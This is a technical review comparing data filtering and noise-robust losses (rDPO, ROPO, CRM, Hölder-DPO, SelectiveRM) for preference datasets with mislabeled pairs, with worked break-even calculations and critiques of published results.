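Most filters need an outside check on the labels to decide which pairs to train on, such as test questions, extra labels for the same pair or the scores of other models. Most robust losses use only the recorded labels and the model's own margins. If filtering gives better results than a robust loss, the reason may therefore be the extra information rather than the removal of pairs.

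### Testing the annotators

In the oldest filtering method, developers mix test questions with known answers into an annotator's normal work and drop annotators who miss too many. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study a version in which annotators earn a bonus for passing. In one of their models, an annotator answers carefully with probability θ and otherwise guesses. Half of the guesses are wrong, so the annotator's flip rate is (1 − θ)/2.

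A test question needs a near-certain answer and the same format as normal questions. Certainty matters because it makes careless annotators easier to detect. Suppose one annotator is careful and another guesses 40% of the time. On pairs with an obvious answer, the careful annotator is always right and the guesser is right 80% of the time, so the guesser has only a 1% chance of getting 20 such questions right. On pairs where careful people split 60–40, the careful annotator chooses the more popular response 60% of the time and the guesser 56%, so telling them apart by two standard errors would take about 600 questions. The matching format keeps annotators from recognising test questions and making an effort only on those.

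In experiments on Prolific, a platform that recruits study participants, questions with obvious answers revealed annotators' behaviour better than the usual survey checks. But these questions measure care more than skill, so someone who works carefully and still misses subtle falsehoods will pass.

### Comparing several labels for the same pair

Agreement filters require more than one label per pair. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes a typical procedure in which three to five people independently rate how strongly they prefer one response, and the developers keep the three ratings that agree most. They then discard the pair if those three differ by more than two points. For example, they would keep a pair rated −1, −1 and +1 but discard one rated −1, +1 and +2. The stated reason for discarding such pairs is that the task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important,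 but the filter does not distinguish between these cases.

This kind of filtering can discard a lot of work. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), up to five people rated each response, and the developers again kept the three closest ratings. They also removed annotators who consistently disagreed with others. By the end, they had discarded about half of all annotations.

High agreement after filtering for agreement is weak evidence that the labels are accurate. When annotators must choose the better of two responses, at least three of any five labels will match, even if everyone guessed. Agreement filters also remove pairs on which people are evenly split, where neither label is a mistake.

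Majority voting keeps those pairs but exaggerates the preference. A majority of three annotators will favour the first response 65% of the time if 60% of people prefer it, and 97% of the time if 90% do. Zhang and colleagues describe majority voting as standard practice. They also trained reward models on every label as a separate example, which preserves splits such as 60–40.

### Checking labels with models

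Models can check labels without any further human work. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compare 13 cleaning methods in a benchmark called PrefCleanBench. Its model-based filters find suspect pairs in three ways:

- **Reward gaps.** Train eight reward models on the dataset itself, average the reward difference between the labelled winner and loser, and flag the 10 to 40% of pairs with the lowest values.
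- **Votes.** Score both responses with six publicly available reward models, and flag a pair if more than half of them, or all of them, prefer the labelled loser.
- **A language-model judge.** Ask GPT-4o to rate both responses from 1 to 10, and flag a pair if the labelled loser gets the higher rating.

A developer can then remove the flagged pairs or reverse their labels.

Unlike the other filters, reward gaps don't add outside information, because the eight models learn from the same labels they check. They therefore pick up any bias that most annotators share, as do losses that rely on the model's own margins.

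Yeh and Li estimate that running the GPT-4o judge on the 160,800 training pairs in Anthropic's dialogues costs about $350. On four H200 GPUs, voting takes less than 6 hours and computing reward gaps takes less than 16 hours. Human checks cost far more. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large preference-data project, puts each human-annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70. At those prices, a second human label for every pair in Anthropic's data would cost between $16,000 and $113,000.

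### When removing pairs pays

Filtering lowers the flip rate but also shrinks the dataset. The sample-cost factor from the theory of rDPO, 1/(1 − 2η)², puts both effects on one scale. By that factor, n pairs with flip rate η are worth about n(1 − 2η)² clean pairs. A filter that keeps a share k of the data and leaves a flip rate of η′ therefore pays if

k(1 − 2η′)² > (1 − 2η)²

A set of 1,000 pairs with 200 flips scores (1 − 0.4)² = 0.36. Suppose a filter drops 250 pairs. If 120 of them are flips, 80 flips remain among 750 pairs, so the flip rate η′ is 0.107 and the score rises to 0.75 × 0.787² = 0.46. If only 60 are flips, η′ is 0.187 and the score falls to 0.75 × 0.627² = 0.29, even though the remaining labels are slightly cleaner. The filter breaks even when about 85 of the 250 dropped pairs, or 34%, are flips.

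The rule also gives a threshold for a single pair. With C correct labels and F flipped ones, the dataset is worth (C − F)²/(C + F) clean pairs. Removing a pair whose label is wrong with probability s lowers C − F by 1 − 2s on average, and C + F by 1. In a large dataset the value rises if

s > ¼ + η/2

At η = 0.2 the threshold is 35%, so dropping a label can help even when it is more likely right than wrong. By the same reasoning, reversing a label is better than removing the pair only when s exceeds ¾ − η/2, which is 65% here. Removal is best when s is between the two thresholds.

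These thresholds show why the quality of the check matters so much. Suppose again that 200 of 1,000 labels are flips, and that each checking model is right about 80% of pairs, with independent errors:

| Check | Flips flagged | Correct labels flagged | Score if removed | Score if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| One model | 160 | 160 | 0.53 | 0.36 |
| More than half of six models | 180 | 14 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
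| All six models | 52 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

With one model, half of the flagged labels are correct. Reversing the flagged labels adds as many errors as it fixes, but removing them still helps. The majority vote does much better because it flags few correct labels. Real reward models share some of their errors, so voting would help less than it does in the table.

Instead of deleting the pairs that a check flags as suspect, a developer can keep them and give them a separate flip rate in the loss. If the developer knows the flip rates of both the suspect pairs and the rest, this is never worse than deletion, under the same approximation. In the example above where filtering loses, the 250 dropped pairs have a flip rate of 24% and are still worth about 68 clean pairs, which such a loss could use. In the example where filtering wins, keeping the dropped pairs makes no practical difference, because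 48% of their labels are wrong and together they are worth less than one clean pair.

### Filtering under simulated noise

Gao and colleagues tested filtering with errors they controlled. They fine-tuned T5-Large, a 770-million-parameter language model, on Reddit summaries and on Anthropic's helpfulness dialogues. An 11-billion-parameter reward model supplied the "true" rewards. They sampled eight responses to each prompt, grouped them into four pairs and labelled the pairs with one of three kinds of noise:

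- random flips at a fixed rate
- Bradley-Terry draws, with a temperature that makes choices more or less consistent
- comparisons of reward scores to which they had added normally distributed errors

The second and third kinds produce mistakes mostly on close pairs. At equal error rates, all three kinds did similar harm. Below a 30% error rate, raising the rate by 10 percentage points lowered the trained model's win rate over the starting model by less than 10 points, but above 40% the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, the trained model won more than half of its comparisons.

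The filter computes each pair's confidence as σ of the true reward difference and keeps only pairs above a threshold. A threshold of 0.8 removed more than half of the pairs and consistently improved results for both kinds of noise that affect close pairs. By the break-even rule, a filter that keeps half the data has to cut a 20% flip rate to below 7.6%, which is plausible when the errors cluster among close pairs. A threshold of 0.99 left too little data, and performance suffered.

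The filter left the rate of random flips unchanged at every threshold because it measures how far apart the two responses are and ignores the recorded label. A filter that compared the recorded label with the true reward would have found every random flip. The result is a reason for caution about dropping close pairs, but not evidence that filtering in general fails against random flips.

The benefit for Bradley-Terry draws is harder to interpret, because the ordinary loss already allows for their chance variation. Removing close pairs leaves pairs with larger reward differences, so training may move the model further from its starting point, and the win rate doesn't penalise that. Gao and colleagues also filtered using the true reward, which a developer with real data would have to estimate.

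Stronger regularisation was a poor alternative to filtering in these experiments. Raising β, which keeps the model closer to the reference model, generally failed to reduce the damage from noise and sometimes made it worse. More dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, clearly hurt. All the experiments used the DPO loss, so the conclusion that filtering is the most effective remedy doesn't cover robust losses.

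### PrefCleanBench

Yeh and Li tested the cleaning methods on four real datasets without adding noise. They trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on each cleaned dataset and scored its responses with a separate reward model. The table shows the average reward for some of the methods:

| Cleaning | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
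| Majority vote, remove | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Majority vote, reverse | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |
| Unanimous vote, remove | 6.28 | 4.05 | 3.27 | 5.21 |
| GPT-4o judge, remove | 6.11 | 4.19 | 6.93 | 5.66 |
| Reward gap, remove | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Keep the 6,000 most complex prompts | 6.72 | 4.00 | 7.03 | 6.52 |

Removing pairs by majority vote gave the highest reward on all four datasets, but cleaning lowered the average reward in 30 of the 52 combinations of method and dataset. Yeh and Li also report a "win-tie rate" against a baseline model trained on the uncleaned data, and nearly all of the 13 methods score above 50%. This rate counts ties as successes, however, so a model exactly as good as that baseline would also score above 50%.

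For methods tested both ways, removing flagged pairs beat reversing their labels in 16 of 20 comparisons. One explanation, based on the break-even calculation, is that too many of the flagged labels were correct. Yeh and Li found another when they read 50 pairs that the majority vote had flagged in HelpSteer2. Many had poor prompts, such as a bare greeting or a request for product descriptions without any product data. Both responses to such a prompt are usually generic or invented, so reversing the label cannot improve the pair.

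Their explanation for the GPT-4o judge's weaker results is less convincing. They argue that when both responses are harmful, a single judge has to pick one and keeps the pair about half the time, while six reward models give mixed votes and are more likely to remove it. But removal requires at least four of the six votes. If each vote were a coin toss, that would happen only 34% of the time, so the committee would remove fewer of these pairs than the single judge.

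Some of the differences probably have little to do with wrong labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that all six models reject cut the reward from 6.32 to 3.27, while removing every pair that a majority rejects, which includes all of those pairs, raised it to 8.48. It is hard to see how label noise could cause both changes. Yeh and Li report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the results vary by chance.

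The filter for complex prompts ignores the labels. On Anthropic's data it keeps less than 4% of the pairs, yet it raised the average reward from 6.00 to 6.72. Under the break-even rule, that gain should be impossible at a flip rate of 20%, where a filter has to keep at least 36% of the data to help, even if every remaining label is correct. Better prompts may explain the gain, and so may shorter training, because one pass took about 94 steps instead of 2,500. Yeh and Li also used the cleaned data for an earlier stage, in which the model learns to imitate the preferred responses, so part of any gain could come from that stage.

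One paper suggests that removing 20 to 30% of pairs is best, in line with estimates of the noise in Anthropic's data. Its experiments varied the percentage removed for two methods on four datasets. The average reward was highest at 10% in four of the eight cases, at 20 or 30% in three, and at 40% in one, so the results don't support a general recommendation.

### Cleaning combined with other training methods

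The majority-vote filter helps with a range of training methods. Yeh and Li combined it with eight preference-training methods, including rDPO, and it raised the average reward in 30 of 32 cases. One of the two exceptions was a large drop, from 6.92 to 4.31 on HelpSteer2 with CPO, a variant of DPO without a reference model.

| Average reward | Anthropic-HH | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
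|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, no cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| DPO, majority vote | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| rDPO, no cleaning | 4.24 | 3.66 | 4.90 | 5.81 |
| rDPO, majority vote | 5.39 | 3.79 | 6.04 | 6.16 |

On three of the four datasets, cleaning improved rDPO and DPO by almost the same amount. If rDPO had already neutralised the wrong labels, removing them should have helped it less. This suggests that the filter removes something that a correction for random flips doesn't address, such as systematic errors or poor prompts. But rDPO did worse than DPO on every dataset, with and without cleaning. An assumed flip rate that was too high could account for this, but Yeh and Li don't list the rate among their settings.

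Yeh and Li propose that noise-robust methods such as rDPO benefit more from the filter for complex prompts because they need less label cleaning. But the evidence for this is weak, since with rDPO each of the two filters gave the higher average reward on two datasets.

The effect of filtering also depends on the starting model and the dataset. Across five base models, the majority vote raised the reward in all ten tests on Anthropic-HH and PKU-SafeRLHF, but in only five of ten on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. HelpSteer2's developers had already filtered it heavily, which may have left less to remove.

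The model that scored the responses was not among the six voters. Yeh and Li repeated the scoring with two other reward models, and the majority vote still performed best in most cases. But one of the two has the same developer as one of the voters, and reward models in general may favor similar responses, so the higher scores are weaker evidence than human judgments would be, as with *RLTHF*. In a small comparison on 50 prompts, people and GPT-4o agreed well, which is somewhat reassuring.

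### More labels per pair or more pairs

Agreement filters and majority votes require repeated labels, and the same money could buy labels for new pairs instead. At a flip rate of 0.2, a majority of three labels is wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104. One pair with three labels is worth (1 − 2 × 0.104)² = 0.63 clean pairs, while three pairs with one label each are worth 3 × 0.36 = 1.08. By this calculation, single labels are the better purchase at every flip rate below one half if new pairs cost nothing beyond their labels.

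New pairs cost money because someone has to find a prompt and generate two responses. At a flip rate of 0.2, three labels per pair are better value than one when an unlabelled pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. This threshold is 4.1 at a flip rate of 0.1 and 0.7 at 0.4. Repeated labels therefore make most sense when labels are noisy and pairs are expensive. For ordinary chatbot prompts, generating two responses probably costs less than a human judgement, which favours single labels.

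*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) studied the same choice for ordinary classification on 12 datasets. When labels were right 60% of the time and a new example cost three times as much as a label, five labels per example beat single labels on 11 datasets and tied on the other. This matches the calculation above, in which the five-label plan gives about 1.7 times the value per unit of cost. But repeated labels sometimes did better even when new examples were free, which contradicts the calculation. The paper used decision trees without any correction for noise, and such models can fit individual wrong labels closely.

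Sheng and colleagues found that choosing which examples to relabel helped more than relabelling all of them in turn. They prioritised examples for which both the existing labels and the model's prediction were uncertain. At 60% label accuracy, this raised average model accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5% for the same number of labels.

Later work supports single labels more strongly. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, estimate each worker's reliability by comparing their labels with a model's predictions, then retrain the model using that estimate. They prove an error bound implying that one label per example is the best use of a fixed budget if workers are right at least 82.5% of the time.

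At 80% accuracy, their bound slightly favours three labels, the opposite of the result above. The difference comes from their loss, which weights each possible label by its posterior probability. With one label per example, this is label smoothing, and the bound treats the smoothing as additional noise, so the penalty on the error is 1/(1 − 2η)² instead of 1/(1 − 2η). For the classification error they analyse, smoothing at a common rate only rescales the loss and can't change the best model, so the extra penalty appears to come from a proof that is looser than necessary. In their image-recognition experiments, single labels were indeed best at much lower accuracy, including with real annotators.

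*Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared ways to allocate 12,000 labels on language tasks. Labelling 12,000 examples once always beat labelling 4,000 examples three times and taking the majority. On natural language inference, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the average scores were 58.7 and 56.9. Labelling 10,000 examples once, then adding two more labels to each of the 1,000 with the highest training loss, scored 59.1, close to the 59.2 of a model that learned the error rates from single labels. Correct labels for all 12,000 examples gave 59.6, so rechecking those 1,000 examples recovered a little under half of the possible gain over single labels.

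### What the break-even rule leaves out

The rule comes from an upper bound for random flips, so it compares guarantees, not actual results. It also treats all pairs as equally informative. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set gave almost no improvement, while adding curated pairs helped steadily. Under the rule, the uncurated pairs should have helped unless their flip rate was well above the starting set's. Systematic errors or repetitive content would explain the result better than random flips.

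Filtering out close pairs may also discard useful training data. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that, on a limited budget, labeling pairs with small predicted reward margins worked better. The labels came from a simulated annotator, and the study did not account for such pairs being harder to judge. A small predicted margin can mean that the responses are equally good or that the model hasn't yet learned the difference. In the second case, dropping the pair removes an example of a difference the model still needs to learn.

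The rule accounts for how many correct labels a filter removes, but not which ones. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 labels, all correct, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. A judge that favours long answers flags 40% of the pairs in which the shorter response won. Removing them leaves 500 wins for longer responses and 300 for shorter ones. A model that can distinguish length but not quality would learn that the longer response is better 62.5% of the time.

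## Robust losses and filtering compared in experiments

The last section mostly compared filters with no treatment. A fair comparison between a filter and a robust loss would give both the same noisy labels, outside information and budget. None of the studies below meets all three conditions, but several test robust losses and filters on the same flipped labels, and two use a robust loss to decide which pairs to drop.

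### How weighting becomes filtering

ROPO, whose loss an earlier section described, also drops pairs during training. Liang and colleagues derive this step from an optimisation problem. Each of the N pairs gets a weight w between 0 and 1, and the weights must add up to (1 − ρ)N, where ρ is the share of pairs to remove. Training then looks for the model and the weights that together minimise

(1/N) · Σ wᵢ · lossᵢ

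If the weights did not have to add up to a fixed total, setting them all to zero would minimize the weighted loss. They prove that with the fixed total, the best weights are all 0 or 1. For a given model, the weighted loss is linear in the weights, so moving weight from a high-loss pair to a low-loss one always lowers it. Suppose three pairs have losses of 0.2, 0.5 and 2.0, and the weights must add up to 2. Equal weights of two-thirds give a weighted loss of 1.8, while weights of 1, 1 and 0 give 0.7. A scheme meant to weight pairs by quality therefore deletes the ones with the highest loss. RE-PO's weights stay fractional because they are probabilities that a label is correct and don't have to add up to a fixed total.

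ROPO alternates between training the model on the pairs it has kept and dropping the fraction ρ of pairs with the highest loss. Neither step should raise the objective, which cannot fall below zero, so its value converges. But the dropped pairs may not be the flipped ones, because a model that had learned a wrong preference would drop correctly labeled pairs and the objective would still fall.

ROPO's last step reuses the prompts of the dropped pairs. The model generates K new responses to each prompt, and ROPO pairs each new response with each of the two originals, labels the original as better, and adds the pair with the lowest loss among the 2K candidates. This assumes that even the worse original is better than the model's new responses, which becomes less plausible as the model improves. Choosing the lowest loss also favors the pair whose label already best fits the model's preferences.

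### What the filter adds to the loss

Liang and colleagues trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets with 0, 20 or 40% of the labels flipped at random. In their main experiments, they dropped 20% of pairs. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. GPT-4 compared Mistral-7B's answers on the AlpacaEval prompts with those of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Win rate (%) | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
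|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 90.6 | 86.2 | 82.7 |
| rDPO | 87.0 | 84.5 | 83.2 |
| cDPO | 76.3 | 63.6 | 58.9 |
| ROPO's loss alone | 89.2 | 87.6 | 86.3 |
| ROPO's loss and filter | 89.4 | 88.2 | 88.1 |
| Full ROPO, with new responses | 91.1 | 88.6 | 87.7 |

With 40% of labels flipped, the loss alone scores 3.7 points higher than DPO, adding the filter gains another 1.7, and adding the new responses loses 0.4. The preprint calls filtering the most effective part of the method, but in these figures the loss contributes about twice as much as the filter at both noise levels. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so the filter's 1.7 points amount to 14 answers, about the size of the sampling error.

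The ablation adds the filter only after the robust loss, so it doesn't show what the same filter would do for ordinary DPO. A separate test suggests the filter would help DPO little. With Llama-2-7B on Reddit summaries, the highest-loss fifth of pairs was 60% flips under ROPO, but only about 34% under DPO. At a flip rate of 20%, the data's value under the break-even rule from the last section is 0.36 before filtering, 0.51 after ROPO's filter and 0.36 after DPO's. Both losses would rank the pairs identically for any one model, so the difference must come from what each model learned. The DPO model's losses on flipped and correct pairs grew more alike as training went on, as they would if it were memorising the flips.

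The win rates on the summaries fit this explanation. With Mistral-7B and 20% of the labels flipped, DPO fell from 56.8% after one pass through the data to 48.6% after three, while ROPO rose from 68.8% to 77.8%. But ROPO also led DPO by 16 points on the summaries with no flips added. Liang and colleagues attribute this lead to noise already in the data. The new responses could also account for some of the lead, and the ablation covers only UltraFeedback.

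ROPO had the highest win rate in all 18 combinations of model, dataset and flip rate. rDPO scored below DPO in all six combinations of model and dataset without added flips, above it in three of six at 20% flips, and above it in all six at 40%. The lower scores without added flips are expected, because rDPO was correcting for flips that were mostly absent. cDPO's 14-point deficit without added flips is harder to explain and suggests that its ε was too large.

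The filter also has a setting, the share of pairs it drops. Dropping 20 or 30% generally worked better than 10%, and Liang and colleagues recommend 20%. They acknowledge that a fixed share can remove too much or too little. On a clean dataset, the filter would remove only correctly labeled pairs.

### Letting another model choose

ROPO filters pairs using the model it is training, so an early mistake can bias the filtering and persist. *Two Minds Better Than One* (Zhang, Jing and colleagues, 2025) introduces Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM), which trains two reward models that choose pairs for each other. In every batch, each model passes the 70 or 80% of pairs with the lowest ordinary loss to its partner, which trains on them. Before every pass through the data, CRM also sorts all pairs from the largest margin to the smallest, so that both models learn the easy comparisons first.

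The experiments compared CRM with three robust losses on Anthropic's dialogues, UltraFeedback and Skywork-Reward, using 3-billion-parameter Llama-3 models and randomly flipped preference labels. The table averages accuracy over five tests, two on held-out pairs from the training datasets and three on RewardBench.

| Average accuracy (%) | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 72.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
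| cDPO | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| rDPO | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| ROPO | 73.2 | 69.7 | 57.7 |
| CRM | 76.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |

The robust losses gain about 2 points at 20% flips and nothing at 40%. ROPO's row probably shows its loss without its filter, since Zhang and colleagues describe ROPO as a way of weighting gradients. CRM leads at every flip rate, but most of its advantage doesn't depend on the added flips. When Zhang and colleagues trained on Anthropic's dialogues, CRM's lead over the ordinary loss on RewardBench was 11.1 points with no added flips and 9.9 points with 40%.

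Their ablation on the same data separates sorting from filtering:

| RewardBench accuracy (%) | No flips | 20% flips | 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 66.5 | 65.8 | 64.4 |
| One model filtering its own data | 71.2 | 70.4 | 67.6 |
| Sorting, no filtering | 73.7 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| Two models filtering for each other, no sorting | 75.1 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| CRM | 77.6 | 76.2 | 74.4 |

Sorting the pairs gains about 7 points without removing any, and also filtering them adds another 3 to 4. A model that filtered its own data did better than one trained with the ordinary loss but worse than one trained with sorting alone. This supports the worry about filters that rely on the model being trained, although the result is for reward models, whereas ROPO's own tests used DPO.

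Training two models takes more compute, and Zhang and colleagues are unusual in accounting for it. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen models reached 77.2% on RewardBench, while a single 7-billion-parameter model trained with the ordinary loss reached 73.0% with about 10% less training compute. Averaging two independently trained models gave only 68.8%, so the exchange of pairs matters more than the second model. Zhang and colleagues did not give the robust losses the same compute, for example by training a larger model with rDPO.

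CRM is also only modestly better at finding flips. With 40% of UltraFeedback's labels flipped, the 40% of pairs with the highest loss were 83% flips under CRM and 78% flips under a reward model trained with the ordinary loss. By the break-even rule, deleting those pairs would raise the value of the data from 0.04 to 0.36 with CRM's ranking and to 0.30 with the ordinary model's. A developer could therefore get much of the benefit by training one ordinary reward model, deleting the pairs with the highest loss, and retraining from scratch on the rest.

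### What perfect cleaning would be worth

In experiments with added flips, training with the ordinary loss on the original labels shows what a perfect filter would achieve by finding and reversing every added flip. Skywork-Reward, the third dataset in the CRM study, is the clearest example because its developers had already curated it heavily. A reward model trained on it with the ordinary loss scored 83.9% on RewardBench. Flipping 20% of the labels cut this to 69.4%. The three robust losses raised the score to between 73.7 and 74.8%, and CRM raised it to 78.8%. The robust losses therefore recovered about a third of the lost points, and CRM about two-thirds.

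On the original Skywork pairs, the same robust losses scored between 81.3 and 81.9%, about 2 points below the ordinary loss. That drop is worth accepting if the labels are noisy, but a developer who has already curated the data carefully gains nothing from it. CRM scored 86.2% on the original pairs, so its gain there cannot come from undoing added flips.

In the ROPO experiment on UltraFeedback, flipping 40% of labels lowered DPO's performance by 7.9 points. ROPO's loss recovered 3.7 points, adding the filter raised this to 5.4, and rDPO recovered 0.6. Perfect cleaning is unavailable in practice, but the points that ROPO's loss did not recover show how much a good filter could add to a robust loss.

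### A robust loss as a detector

A developer can also use a robust loss once to find suspect pairs and then train with the ordinary loss on the rest. Fujisawa and colleagues do this with Hölder-DPO. After training, they rank all pairs by q, the probability the model gives to the recorded label, and delete those with the lowest values. To decide how many to delete, they estimate the share of flips, which at the default setting of γ = 2 comes to

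1 − (mean of q)(mean of q²) / (mean of q³)

If a quarter of the pairs have q = 0 and the rest all have the same higher value, the formula gives exactly 25%. It gives the same answer when annotators make no mistakes but split 75–25 on each pair. Hölder-DPO pushes the model towards certainty on every comparison, so the minority labels end up with q near zero and the formula counts them as flips.

On Anthropic's dialogues, with no labels deliberately flipped, the estimated share of mislabeled pairs was about 25%. Fujisawa and colleagues removed the suspect pairs and retrained Phi-2, a small model from Microsoft, with several losses. For every loss, GPT-4 preferred the responses of the model trained on the cleaned data to those of the model trained on the full data. DPO and Dr. DPO on the cleaned data also beat Hölder-DPO on the full data.

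This is the closest any of these studies comes to a like-for-like comparison, because the filter and the loss use the same signal and no outside help. The filter performed better but required a second training run. Fujisawa and colleagues reason that ordinary DPO learns better once the flipped pairs are gone. That would make sense, since Hölder-DPO gives little weight to correctly labeled hard pairs. But the result comes from one small model on one dataset. A control that deletes a random quarter of the pairs would strengthen it by showing how much of the gain comes from shorter training.

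Many of the removed pairs were also not flips in the usual sense. Fujisawa and colleagues read some of them and found prompts that a model should refuse, with two responses that both supplied the information. Neither order of such a pair teaches the model to refuse, so a loss that corrects for flips cannot help, but deleting the pair can. Deletion could also help with the poor prompts Yeh and Li found in HelpSteer2.

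In a controlled test on film reviews with 40% of the labels flipped, the setting γ changed how much the filter removed:

| Setting | Share flagged | Flips among the flagged | Value if deleted | Value if reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 2 | 24% | 93% | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| γ = 6 | 41% | 83% | 0.38 | 0.56 |

The last two columns apply the break-even rule, under which the untreated data are worth 0.04. The more aggressive filter makes more mistakes but is still much better, because at this noise level each remaining flipped label does more harm than losing a correct one. Fujisawa and colleagues report nearly perfect detection on HH-Golden, which is an easy case because GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses and an older model wrote the others.

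### Reversing, smoothing or discounting suspect pairs

A developer with a list of suspect pairs has gentler options than deleting them. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) compared some of these options in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, using Anthropic's dialogues without added noise. They trained ten reward models on the same pairs in different random orders and averaged the ten margins for each pair. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs, meaning that the models on balance contradicted a label they had trained on.

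They checked this measure on held-out pairs that GPT-4 had also labelled. GPT-4's label matched the recorded one for 96% of the 500 pairs with the highest average margins, 54% of those with averages near zero, and 16% of the 500 with the lowest. One pair near zero consisted of two almost identical questions about what kind of running the user wanted to do. If GPT-4's labels were correct, 84% of the recorded labels in the lowest group were wrong. That is well above 65%, the point at which reversing a label becomes better than removing the pair when the flip rate is 20%.

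The next experiment supports this. Wang and colleagues divided the training data into tenths by average margin and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than chance, and those trained on the next two did about as well as chance. Reversing the labels in the two lowest tenths made those pairs useful training data.

They then trained on the full dataset in four ways:

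- reversing the suspect labels
- adding a margin to the loss for every pair
- reversing the suspect labels and adding the margin
- smoothing the labels with a negative average and adding the margin

Unlike cDPO, the smoothing here applies only to suspect pairs. With smoothing below one half, the target still favours the recorded label. In the lowest group, where 84% of labels appear to be wrong, the right target for the recorded winner would be 0.16. Smoothing below one half reduces the harm from these labels but doesn't use the evidence that the other response is probably better.

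The margin uses the ten models' average μ in the loss −log σ(z − μ). (The printed formula puts μ outside the logarithm, where it would have no effect on training.) At the start of training, when z is near zero, a pair with μ = −2 has a gradient weight of 0.12 instead of 0.5, so the margin should also discount suspect labels, but it did not prevent overfitting. Models trained with the ordinary loss or with the margin alone peaked at around 4,500 steps on the original held-out labels and then declined. Their accuracy fluctuated widely on held-out pairs with GPT-4's labels. The three variants that reversed or smoothed suspect labels were stable on both sets of labels.

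Despite this, the ordinary loss and the margin alone scored higher than the other variants on the original held-out labels. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that those models had fitted noise that is also present in the held-out labels. If GPT-4's labels are more reliable, a developer who chose a method by its accuracy on the noisy held-out pairs would have chosen the wrong one.

The three denoised reward models also made later reinforcement learning more stable, even without the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In GPT-4-turbo's evaluation, the resulting responses improved greatly on harmful prompts and less on 100 requests for help. Wang and colleagues do not say whether reversal or smoothing works better, and deletion was not among their four methods.

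Researchers disagree about whether reversing flipped preference pairs works better than removing them. Cho and colleagues argue that filtering wastes information, because a flipped pair still shows which response is better once a model detects the flip. In their ablation with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a version of PLC-DPO that only reduced the weight of uncertain pairs won 53.4% of comparisons with DPO, while the full method won 59.0%. Yeh and Li usually found removal better. Both results can be consistent with the break-even thresholds, because reversal requires a more accurate check than removal.

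### Errors that depend on the response

Experiments that flip labels at random favor losses that assume random flips. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead flipped labels at rates that varied with the response. As in the CleanRM experiments, each label rated a single response as good or bad. The reward models were small networks on top of fixed representations from an existing reward model.

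SelectiveRM matches recorded labels with the reward model's predictions. Matching one response's label with another's prediction carries a penalty, which is the distance between the two responses' representations plus the loss between label and prediction. SelectiveRM seeks the matching with the lowest total penalty but only has to match a share κ of the data. A label that contradicts the predictions for similar responses has a high penalty, so it is left out and has no effect on that training step. The selection therefore depends on the predictions for similar responses, whereas ROPO and CRM use only the model's loss on the pair itself.

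The table shows the share of variance in clean test labels that some of the 16 methods explained.

| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.087 | 0.395 | 0.642 |
| Forward correction | 0.116 | 0.409 | 0.668 |
| Co-teaching | 0.119 | 0.416 | 0.671 |
| Negative label smoothing | 0.195 | 0.441 | 0.703 |
| CSGN | 0.222 | 0.436 | 0.738 |
| ILDE | 0.275 | 0.456 | 0.752 |
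| SelectiveRM | 0.308 | 0.461 | 0.772 |

The comparison leaves out cDPO and rDPO but includes methods closely related to the losses for preference pairs. Forward correction is the mixture likelihood for ordinary labels, and negative label smoothing has the same form as rDPO. Co-teaching, which CRM builds on, has two networks exchange their low-loss examples. It scored within 0.01 of forward correction on all three datasets, so a basic filter and a basic correction performed about equally well, and negative label smoothing beat both.

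The larger gains came from methods that use more information about each response. CSGN and ILDE allow errors to depend on the response, and SelectiveRM compares each response with its neighbours. On HelpSteer, matching all the data by label alone explained 0.123 of the variance. Adding the distance between responses raised this to 0.259, and leaving out the worst matches instead raised it to 0.279. Either change alone achieves most of what the full method does. CleanRM, which uses trusted labels to correct the loss, scored higher still on all three datasets in a similar set-up. The information a method uses about the errors seems to matter more than whether it drops labels or corrects the loss.

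The differences between methods are smaller in the finished language model. Pan and colleagues used several of the reward models to train Qwen2.5-7B and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 judge its safety on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. The safety scores were 0.727 with ordinary training, 0.730 with CSGN, 0.740 with ILDE and 0.745 with SelectiveRM.

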